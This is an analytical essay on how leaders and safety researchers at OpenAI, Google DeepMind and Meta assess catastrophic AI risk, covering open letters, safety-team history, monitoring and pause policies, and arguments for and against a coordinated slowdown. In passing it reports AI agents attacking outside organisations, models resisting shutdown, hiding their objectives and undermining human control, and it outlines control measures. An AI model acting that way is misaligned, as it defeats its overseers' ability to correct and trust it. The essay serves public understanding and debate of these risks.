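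In a personal statement, he wrote of "a meaningful risk" that rapidly accelerating AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Ghaffary quotes both remarks in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. He expected that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, they would permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die".

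Unlike Altman and Pachocki, Christiano gave numbers, putting the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these figures express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. They imply that he expects the risk to rise from 4% in the first year to about 6% a year in the following two, if the world gets through the first. His figures seem to refer to loss of control, so they can't be compared directly with Hubinger's estimate for extinction.

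He expected trouble so soon because of recursive self-improvement. He thought that once AI research was fully automated, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade had. Developers also train agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He said he was very uncertain about the timing, and that full automation could be anywhere from several months to several years away.

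Christiano is not an OpenAI employee, and he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, so his views are poor evidence of what OpenAI's staff think. His appointment is better evidence about the company, because OpenAI gave a committee seat to someone who says publicly that it is not on track. The importance of the appointment depends on the committee's power. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that the committee can require safety measures up to halting a model's release. But Christiano is most afraid of AI doing research inside the company, which could go wrong long before there was a model to release.

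### The range of views among staff

In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so readers can learn little about how worried someone is from a signature alone, and more from the comments that some signers added.

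Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". He thought that no company or country would stop on its own, and that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll, whose job title is Misalignment Preparedness, went further, writing that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". His comment appeared on the letter's website and is reproduced in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

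Joshua Achiam signed too, but with reservations. He did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right thing for the government to learn to pace. He hoped that the resulting powers would not be "expansive or excessive". He still thought that pacing might be justified, because so many of AI's new capabilities could be used for both good and harm. Achiam used to head the Mission Alignment team, which dealt more with the company's stated purpose than with the technical problem of alignment, so it is debatable whether he counts as safety staff.

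Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who does alignment work at OpenAI, also signed. In his January 2025 essay "Six Thoughts on AI Safety", he argued that the safety problem would not solve itself and that an automated AI scientist would not solve it either. He also thought that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's expectation of permanent loss of control. He wanted AI to comply with people's wishes robustly and reasonably, and did not think that alignment was about loving humanity. Pachocki, by contrast, wrote that an aligned AI should act with "love for humanity". So OpenAI's senior researchers disagree about what they are trying to build and how badly it could go.

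Some of the most frightened people at OpenAI work outside safety. David Clyde, who works on pretraining, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Geoff Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September, Aidan Clark, a research vice-president, publicly asked for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Dean Ball, who works on policy as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He thought that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

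Other signers were at least as worried about the remedy. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. Joseph Krisciunas called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted what any government might do with such powerful technology. Another employee, Vie McCoy, wrote that she was proud to have signed but did not favour stopping, and promised her accelerationist followers that she would fight a permanent pause.

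A person's job at OpenAI seems to be a poor guide to their view of the risk. Clyde trains models and sounds more alarmed than Achiam, who once ran a team with "alignment" in its name. But all of these people chose to sign, and signers were a small minority. Mowshowitz reproduces a count of 350 OpenAI signatures against 10,473 employees on LinkedIn, or 3.3%. Coxon's remark that many at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart may or may not be true of those who didn't sign. Many of them sell software or run offices and may have had no reason to consider the question.

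### What the company has written and done

OpenAI has traditionally responded to risk with iterative deployment, which means releasing each generation of models before building a much stronger one, so that the company and everyone else can find problems while they are still small. This is a sensible way to learn about misuse, since outsiders think of abuses that no developer would. It helps less with the dangers that now worry Pachocki and Christiano, because a model can escape or sabotage research before its developer releases it, and if people lost control of a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to learn from the failure.

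Before its agents attacked anyone, OpenAI had raised the question in a policy text of whether the whole field should slow development as it approached recursive self-improvement. The text added that "obviously" no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. In September 2026, OpenAI went further and promised to advocate international arrangements for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

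OpenAI's record with its own safety teams is less reassuring. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. In 2026 it also dissolved Mission Alignment. Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work, because the company can move the researchers elsewhere, and the letter's signers include a head of safety, Saachi Jain, and a manager of research on monitoring and alignment, Bowen Baker. But outsiders can more easily notice when safety work loses out to other priorities if it has a named team with promised resources. Dissolving Superalignment was more serious than dissolving Mission Alignment, because Superalignment was working directly on the problem Pachocki now calls unsolved.

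Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sees a similar gap between OpenAI's public statements and its lobbying. Axios quotes his complaint that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In his essay, Pachocki named outside auditors as one way to enforce safety standards. A company can support audits in general and still object to a particular bill, but its support means little if it opposes every bill.

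The pauses of 2026 are the strongest evidence that OpenAI will accept delays and expense for safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped running its most capable models in research settings where they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually resumed this work. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". It paused some training again in September.

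OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. It had focused on the activities it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That expense suggests OpenAI wanted to do more than look careful, but it also had a commercial reason to act, because its agents had just attacked another business.

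### Why OpenAI's tone changed in 2026

OpenAI's people may have spoken differently in 2026 because they had come to believe the danger was greater, because the attack had shaken them, or because they could now say what they had thought for years.

Pachocki's essay is most consistent with a change of belief, though a smaller one than the headlines implied. By his account, he was already alarmed one night in mid-2023, when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would see machines much smarter than people in his lifetime, and he wondered how to alert everyone. By 2026, he says, internal results had also made him confident that progress can continue into recursive self-improvement. Christiano likewise cites the recent pace of progress, and his phrase "I now believe" suggests that he has changed his mind about how soon the danger might come.

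The attack explains the timing of the first pauses, and Altman said it had forced OpenAI to stop training. But OpenAI said it was also slowing down because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires the strictest precautions under its safety framework. The two pieces of news arrived within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how long OpenAI would have paused for either one alone. The attack also can't explain earlier warnings. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described staff at OpenAI and other companies going public with grave concerns in February, five months before the attack.

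Speaking out had also become easier. Fortune (2026) argues that the claim that AI could cause human extinction circulated among researchers for years but stayed mostly outside "acceptable, career-safe political speech". Some OpenAI researchers had spoken only after they left. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler called the race a "very risky gamble" when he announced his departure in January 2025. Until 2024, OpenAI's standard exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company, and Christiano has said that he signed it when he left. A joint letter makes speaking out less risky, because it is awkward to punish an employee for signing something that the chief scientist has also signed.

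This explanation fits junior staff much better than it fits Altman. He called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, when the idea seemed far stranger, and wrote about existential risk again in 2023. Nobody was stopping him from saying the same in 2025. His change in 2026 looks more like a return to an older position, and he says the attack prompted it. Pachocki more plausibly changed his mind about the speed of progress, since he gives technical reasons that do not depend on the attack.

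Dated private messages would help most in telling these explanations apart. If staff had only gained the freedom to speak, their messages from 2024 and 2025 would resemble their public comments in 2026. If new research results had changed their minds, their messages would show more worry when those results came in, perhaps months before July. If the attack was the cause, worry would jump in the second half of July, including among people who had never seen the results.

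It would also help to survey the same employees anonymously several times, with the same question each time. The gap between anonymous and public answers would measure how much people were holding back. Some may still have been holding back when they signed the letter, since 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July withheld their names. But akrolsmir's copy covers every company, and some signers may have wanted to avoid harassment from strangers.

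Outsiders are most likely to learn why OpenAI slowed down from its later conduct. If the attack was the main cause, the company can be expected to return to full speed once it has secured its research systems. If its leaders have come to believe that recursive self-improvement could escape human control, they can be expected to hold back their automated researcher even when no agent has broken out, and to stop opposing the audits that their chief scientist recommends.

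## Google DeepMind: concern without numbers at the top, and a safety team that has published its disagreements

Google DeepMind's founders were discussing the dangers of AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still won't say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Its safety researchers have been more open, and in 2022 some of them published a record of where they disagreed.

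### Legg's early estimates

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, has come closer than the company's other leaders to giving a probability. In 2011 an interviewer asked him how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg said it depended on the time span. For extinction within a year of human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

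The question assumed that developers had done the job badly, and Legg did not say how likely that was, so his overall estimate was probably lower than his answer suggests.

In 2023, he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve the alignment problem by 2028. He also stood by his old forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by then. If the two were independent, the chance of human-level AI by 2028 without a solution would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. They probably aren't independent, because faster AI research might help alignment research or leave it less time. An unsolved problem also doesn't guarantee a disaster, since people might see the danger and hold the system back. But the calculation shows how someone can be fairly optimistic about alignment and still be very worried.

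Legg was optimistic because of progress he thought pessimists had ignored. Early researchers had expected it to be very hard to make a machine understand human values, and he thought later work had dealt with many such difficulties. His argument is a good reply to the fear that AI will misunderstand us, but a weaker one to the fear that it will understand our values and not act on them, which is closer to what Pachocki worried about at OpenAI in 2026.

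Legg also used to raise the risks of AI with job applicants, at a time when many people found such talk "completely bonkers", to see whether they were comfortable thinking far ahead. Lila Ibrahim, then DeepMind's chief operating officer, said talking to Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

### "Non-zero"

Hassabis declined to give a figure when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked for his p(doom) in early 2024. He took the disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic, as a sign that nobody knows. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he called it "nonsense to put a probability on it". He said only that the risk was "non-zero" and that researchers should study it well in advance of human-level AI.

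Ibrahim, now the company's chief AI readiness officer, gave nearly the same answer in August 2026. "It's not zero," she told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She also would not endorse Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036. But she had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and she still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

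Declining to give a number is more honest than making one up, and Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably approve. But "non-zero" could mean one in a million or 60%, and those risks call for very different policies. When experts disagree, it makes more sense to give a wide range, roughly as Legg did in 2011, than to give no estimate. Someone who runs an AI company has to act on some rough idea of the odds, whether or not he shares it.

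### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

Hassabis's proposals are more informative than his answer to Patel. In July 2026 he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably only a few years away. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He called on the United States to set up a body to test the most capable models, based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight.

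The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough, including foreign and open-weight models, would count as a frontier model. Its developer would share it for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train models to pass them.

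The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough, though Hassabis didn't say what evidence would justify one. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. He thought that within 18 months open models could have today's hacking abilities along with much more serious biological and nuclear ones, and that no government could then control them.

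Most of this plan deals with models that are about to be released. That timing makes sense for preventing misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model without access to it, but it does little about Christiano's main fear, which is AI doing research inside the company. Hassabis mentions the need to keep control of self-improving systems, but he places it "on the horizon".

The proposal is open to the charge of regulatory capture that Sacks made against Anthropic, since the rules would also cover the open models that compete with Google's. But Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the threshold, which somewhat weakens the charge.

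Hassabis calls his attitude "cautious optimism". He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space" to do it properly. He writes that the field and society aren't doing so, because companies and countries are racing each other. Taken literally, this is a fairly pessimistic view of the present course. He could consistently think the risk is high if nothing changes and low if governments do as he asks, which may be another reason he dislikes giving a single number.

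### A laboratory inside a larger company

Hassabis runs the laboratory but reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who is responsible for a much larger business. On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, Pichai said that the underlying risk was "pretty high", but he was still optimistic because he expected humanity to rise to the challenge. He argued that if the danger became great enough, everyone would want to prevent it, so the risk would partly correct itself. Earlier that year, at an international AI summit in Paris, he had said that the biggest risk could be missing out.

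Pichai's argument works best for dangers that grow slowly and visibly. It works less well if the first unmistakable sign is the catastrophe itself, or if everyone wants a slowdown but each company wants its rivals to slow down first. His remark in Paris is harder to reconcile with a "pretty high" risk of doom, unless he meant that missing out was the most likely harm rather than the worst.

Google's ownership has advantages for safety. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so Hassabis doesn't have to frighten or reassure investors to keep his laboratory funded. His safety researchers can also study some of the most capable models in the world. But the laboratory's leaders can't make promises on Google's behalf.

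The best evidence of this concerns weapons. Hassabis has said that when DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014, the agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. Google went further in 2018, publishing principles against building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new principles, which contained neither ban. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, the interviewer told him that DeepMind had since been restructured within Google and that various militaries were now buying its technology.

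In 2026 Google signed the kind of deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had refused. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* reports that the contract describes the system as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but also states that Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The language on surveillance and weapons therefore has little force if Google and the government disagree.

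Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, tried to prevent the Pentagon deal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he says that he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways of overseeing military use, and that he sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to him. A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Turner resigned in June and wrote that after the deal he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience".

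His stated reason was the military contract, not the fear of a superintelligence escaping control. But one of his complaints applies to both. Hassabis had told staff that the company's principles hadn't changed, although he had announced the changes himself and the new version left out two explicit prohibitions. In a message to colleagues, Turner asked how he could rely on the careful oversight Hassabis promised if he couldn't trust a statement so easy to check. Outsiders have the same problem with nearly everything AI companies say about their internal safeguards. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since Hassabis could have meant that the underlying values were the same, though that is a generous reading.

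Other staff objected too. In April, about 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees had signed a petition against classified work. In October, a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over the military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reason with "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". Resignations like these are evidence of how far employees trust Google, but counting them as departures over fear of extinction would be misleading.

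### Eight researchers rate the case for disaster

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of 43 arguments for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated how far they agreed with each one, and Victoria Krakovna posted the results that August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The eight made up roughly a third of the people working on alignment at DeepMind then (about 20 to 25), and they spoke for themselves, not the company.

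Krakovna listed nine arguments that drew the most agreement, and they include much of the technical core of Yudkowsky's case. According to these arguments, AI won't stop at human ability, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over. Training a model to pursue a goal doesn't ensure that it ends up with that goal. Developers can't simply train for "aligned" answers, because they have no reliable signal for which answers are aligned. Some problems may first appear when a system is already dangerous.

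The researchers also mostly agreed that corrigibility is unnatural for a system that reasons purely about consequences. Corrigibility means letting people correct the system or switch it off. A system usually can't achieve its goal once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to resist. But the researchers could accept this without being as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, because at least one thought developers could avoid building systems that reason this way, and another rejected his apparent view that everything tends toward such reasoning.

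Their strongest disagreements were largely about what humanity would have to do to survive. Yudkowsky thought somebody would need to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. This would make the problem much harder, because an AI strong enough for a pivotal act is also strong enough to kill everybody, and its developers would have to get it right the first time. The team agreed that someone must end the period of danger, but most didn't think it would take one dramatic move by a few people. Weaker AI might help people negotiate, write better regulations or demonstrate that misalignment is real. One member expected most of the world to support not building the most ambitious systems if people could get much of the wealth from limited ones.

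Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and the team was therefore about politics. If countries and companies can cooperate, developers don't need to rely entirely on aligning a superintelligence at the first attempt.

The team was divided on whether they can. Krakovna listed 16 of the 43 arguments as the most controversial, including the claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. One researcher thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that Western companies could feasibly cooperate and that this might buy enough time. Another thought a global agreement was unlikely, though not impossible if circumstances became extreme enough.

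Members of the safety team also disagreed about how fast AI would improve. One expected both AI development and the wider world to "get very crazy very fast" once AI reached roughly human level, while another thought rapid gains were unlikely. Some were hopeful that people could check the work of a very powerful AI, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Team members also disagreed about whether such an AI would think in concepts humans could recognise.

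Nobody can turn these ratings into a p(doom). The researchers often agreed with a statement but not with the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it, and Krakovna writes that they should have scored the two separately. For example, several mostly agreed that discovering a model's plan to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build a model without one. One of these researchers added that the discovery would still change the whole debate about AI. The published tables also sort the answers to each question from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't tell whether the same two or three people were pessimistic throughout.

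About a year later, Krakovna thought the ratings probably still held for the team, perhaps with a shift towards disagreement, but she hadn't repeated the survey. She had become somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation. She also thought models were becoming useful for alignment research a little faster than they were learning to deceive, though she warned that this could change. Anthropic later admitted that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which suggests she was right to warn about it.

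Krakovna had hoped that safety teams elsewhere would fill in the same survey. Some people asked for the template, but as far as she could tell nobody used it. Comparing safety staff across companies would be much easier if other teams had.

### The assumptions behind the 2025 safety plan

In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, including Legg, Nanda and Turner, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out a common strategy. The paper covers harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and concentrates on those caused by people misusing AI or by AI acting against its developers' intentions. It mostly leaves aside harms that AI causes by mistake and harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no one in particular at fault.

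The plan rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop, and each has practical consequences.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumes that developers will keep using broadly the same methods as today, so it favours safety measures that fit into existing ways of training models. It treats the arrival of very powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it also favours measures that a company could put in place quickly. It assumes that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable people, which means that people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Its main answer is amplified oversight, in which other AI systems help people to judge a model's work. For instance, two copies of a model might argue over an answer and point out each other's errors while a person decides which is right.

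They also think recursive self-improvement may speed up progress. Finally, they assume approximate continuity, meaning that capabilities won't make sudden large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets them plan to test their safety methods on each generation of models and fix what fails before the next one arrives.

In case these methods fail, the plan also treats the model rather like an employee who might be a spy. The company limits what it can reach, watches what it does and blocks anything suspicious.

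In 2022, nearly all of a group of eight DeepMind researchers accepted that AI capabilities need not stop at the human level, but whether capabilities would increase smoothly was a main source of their disagreements. The 2025 plan assumes that they will. If they don't, the strategy loses much of its basis, because developers might never see a weaker version of a fatal problem before they face it.

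Even if the assumption is true, it may offer less protection than it appears to, because it ties progress to inputs such as research effort rather than to time. Suppose the company tests its methods every time total research effort doubles, which now takes six months. If AI systems doing research cut the doubling time to two weeks, progress would still be continuous in this sense, but staff would have about a twelfth of the time to understand each result. Smooth growth in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour if a model starts to deceive people only once it can expect to get away with it, as Anthropic feared in 2023.

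### What safety researchers say now

Individual researchers have since spoken more bluntly than Hassabis or Ibrahim. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His estimate is close to that of Hubinger at Anthropic, though Hubinger's covers only the next decade.

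Nanda has stayed at the company, which is consistent with his estimate. Safety methods have to work on the models that companies are training, and they are much harder to develop and install from outside. This argument resembles Anthropic's "better us than others" but needs weaker assumptions, because one safety researcher staying at Google probably does little to speed up the race. He does have to believe that the company will listen, and Turner's experience is some evidence that it won't, at least on military questions.

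Mary Phuong, another of its safety researchers, has warned people weighing her views that her employer pays her. More researchers should give this warning. Readers can't tell from it how much to adjust for her employment, but pressure from an employer is more likely to make someone sound calm than alarmed.

Former staff have less reason to hold back. Geoffrey Irving, who was helping to recruit for DeepMind's alignment teams in 2022 and later became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the risk at about 50%. That is several times the minimum Nanda gave, although both men chose to work on the same problem at the same laboratory. Both spoke in interviews, and interviewees are not a random sample of safety staff.

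Josh Engels left the company's AGI safety team in late summer 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that he saw "a terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years". Like Hassabis, he didn't know the exact probability. Two days after Engels's post, his former colleague Bilal Chughtai warned that AI could kill all humans and that time to prevent it might be running out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026).

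Turner, who also testified in New York, was one of the more pessimistic. At a summit in October 2026, he put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, and urged companies to slow their largest training runs. He had left Google DeepMind after it signed a contract he thought unethical, and said he would otherwise have stayed a few more months.

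## Meta: dismissal by its leaders and open concern among newer senior researchers

Of the five companies' leaders, Meta's have been the most openly sceptical that AI could kill everyone. In its 2025 review of what AI companies tell the public, the Future of Life Institute judged that Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued more strongly against such fears than anyone else at a major company. LeCun has since left, Zuckerberg has acknowledged that AI systems might escape human control, and some of Meta's newer senior researchers are publicly worried.

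### From "hysterical" to "not in the next year"

In 2014, Zuckerberg brought LeCun and two other colleagues to a meal to help him talk Elon Musk out of his warnings about AI, according to an account from Cade Metz's book reprinted in Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*. They argued that neural networks were a long way from superintelligence, and that DeepMind's systems could score well in games such as Pong but were useless elsewhere and could be switched off by anyone. Zuckerberg's side was right about the systems of 2014, but Musk was worried about later ones. He answered that AI was improving so quickly that it might become dangerous before people realised.

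In 2016 an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. "More hysterical," he said. He expected machines to serve humans by default "unless we really mess something up". According to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he also argued that chess computers played well because people had designed them to, not because they had taught themselves. That argument is weaker now because today's models learn most of their abilities in training, and their developers often discover afterwards what they can do.

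He made a better argument in the same interview. He said people built planes first and worked on flight safety later, and nobody would have built one if safety had come first. Delay also means deaths that self-driving cars and better diagnosis would have prevented, and anyone who wants a slowdown should take those deaths into account. But after early plane crashes, most people were still alive to improve the design, and the two sides disagree about whether that would be true after the worst AI accidents.

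In July 2017, when asked about Musk's latest warning, Zuckerberg said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible" (Fortune, 2017).

By 2023 Meta's leaders were mostly saying that the danger was not here yet. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, told the BBC that many of the warnings concerned superintelligent models that "don't currently exist", according to Fortune (2023). In April 2024 The Verge asked Zuckerberg whether Meta might stop giving its models away. He said he didn't think anything that Meta or others were working on "in the next year" was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. He was explaining why the next few models would be safe to publish, and he made no claim about later ones.

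On a podcast that year he agreed that worrying about bioweapons made sense, but he called deception by AI one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". He said he worried more about "an untrustworthy actor", such as a hostile government or company, having a very strong AI. Most of what he has written about AI safety since then is about who holds the power.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence for everyone", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He had previously thought superintelligence too remote to worry about, and although he was now promising it to the public, he still said little about what could go wrong.

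### LeCun's argument, premise by premise

LeCun was blunter, calling fears of existential risk "complete B.S." He wanted to see a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about superintelligence. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start his own company, so he no longer speaks for the company he left. His argument is still worth examining because few senior people at the five companies have explained in as much detail why they aren't worried.

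He starts from the claim that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. They produce an answer one small piece at a time, and he argues that mistakes build up. If each step has a chance *e* of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, then

P(all *n* steps go right) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer almost never is. LeCun also thinks that text teaches a model too little about the physical world, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world that it can use to plan.

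The main reply is that a model can notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrects 99 of every 100, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.01%, and a 1,000-step answer is correct about 90% of the time. In 2026 one of Meta's own models broke into an outside organisation's computers, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about the house cat. Even if LeCun is right about language models, that only postpones the problem, because he expects another kind of AI to reach human level and is trying to build it.

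His next premise is that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. He thinks humans and chimpanzees want power because they evolved in groups where rank mattered, and he points out that the most intelligent people are seldom the most eager to rule. In his view, a machine without that history would not want power unless somebody gave it that desire.

In a public exchange in 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to LeCun that even a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, whether or not it desires power. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. LeCun may be right, but his case then depends on whether the safeguards work.

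LeCun's remaining premise is that engineers will find safe designs. He proposes systems that can choose only plans satisfying built-in guardrails. Engineers would refine these systems over time, much as they made jet engines extremely reliable without first proving them safe on paper. But the guardrails have to work in situations nobody foresaw, and a system may find plans that satisfy their wording but defeat their purpose. Refinement also requires failures that people survive, as with Zuckerberg's planes. If LeCun is right that progress will be slow, weaker systems will fail first and engineers will have time to learn from them. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan relies on a similar hope.

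These are good reasons for a lower estimate than Hubinger's, but they don't justify dismissing the risk as "complete B.S." They also don't address misuse, because an AI with no goals of its own could still help someone make a pathogen. According to TVW, LeCun most fears "capture and centralized control of AI", because he expects AI to control what people read and hear. Zuckerberg has a similar fear.

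### Zuckerberg's case against a joint slowdown

In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg said he was surprised that so many people developing AI talk in terms "so filled with doom". He didn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. That is a fair question for Anthropic, and Coxon asked much the same thing a month later.

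But Zuckerberg no longer dismissed loss of control as fantasy. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that the risks he listed included increasingly autonomous systems escaping human control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical misuse. He proposed a balance of power in which people keep several competing AI systems, so that none can dominate, and most computing power goes towards people's own goals.

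The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'* quotes him illustrating this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. The analogy works for disputes in which both sides get a hearing, but not well for an engineered virus, because the virus could spread for months while everyone else's AI helped to develop a vaccine. Zuckerberg proposes regulating the physical production of dangerous materials more tightly. This would help only if governments can close off the routes to making them faster than AI opens new ones.

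A balance of power does little to prevent loss of control unless people can trust most of the AI systems. The same is true of Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one.

In September, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg argued on X that no agreement was needed because every company already had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires. He said that trustworthy models will win customers, since users won't want agents that disregard their instructions, and that companies whose models cause harm face "significant liability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). As evidence, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking its rivals to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate,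 rejects industry slowdown calls*).

This is a good argument about harms that customers notice and courts can award damages for. If Meta's agents emptied their owners' bank accounts, customers would leave and Meta would lose the lawsuits. The delay is also some evidence that a company can slow down on its own, although outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was needed for safety work.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could gain $50 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most $2 trillion. Its expected loss is therefore only $20 billion, and it comes out ahead by releasing the model. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to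 sue. Anthropic raised a related problem in its prospectus when it doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident.

Competition for customers is a similarly limited safeguard. Customers can reject a model that visibly misbehaves, but a model that hides its aims until it can act on them would look trustworthy and sell well.

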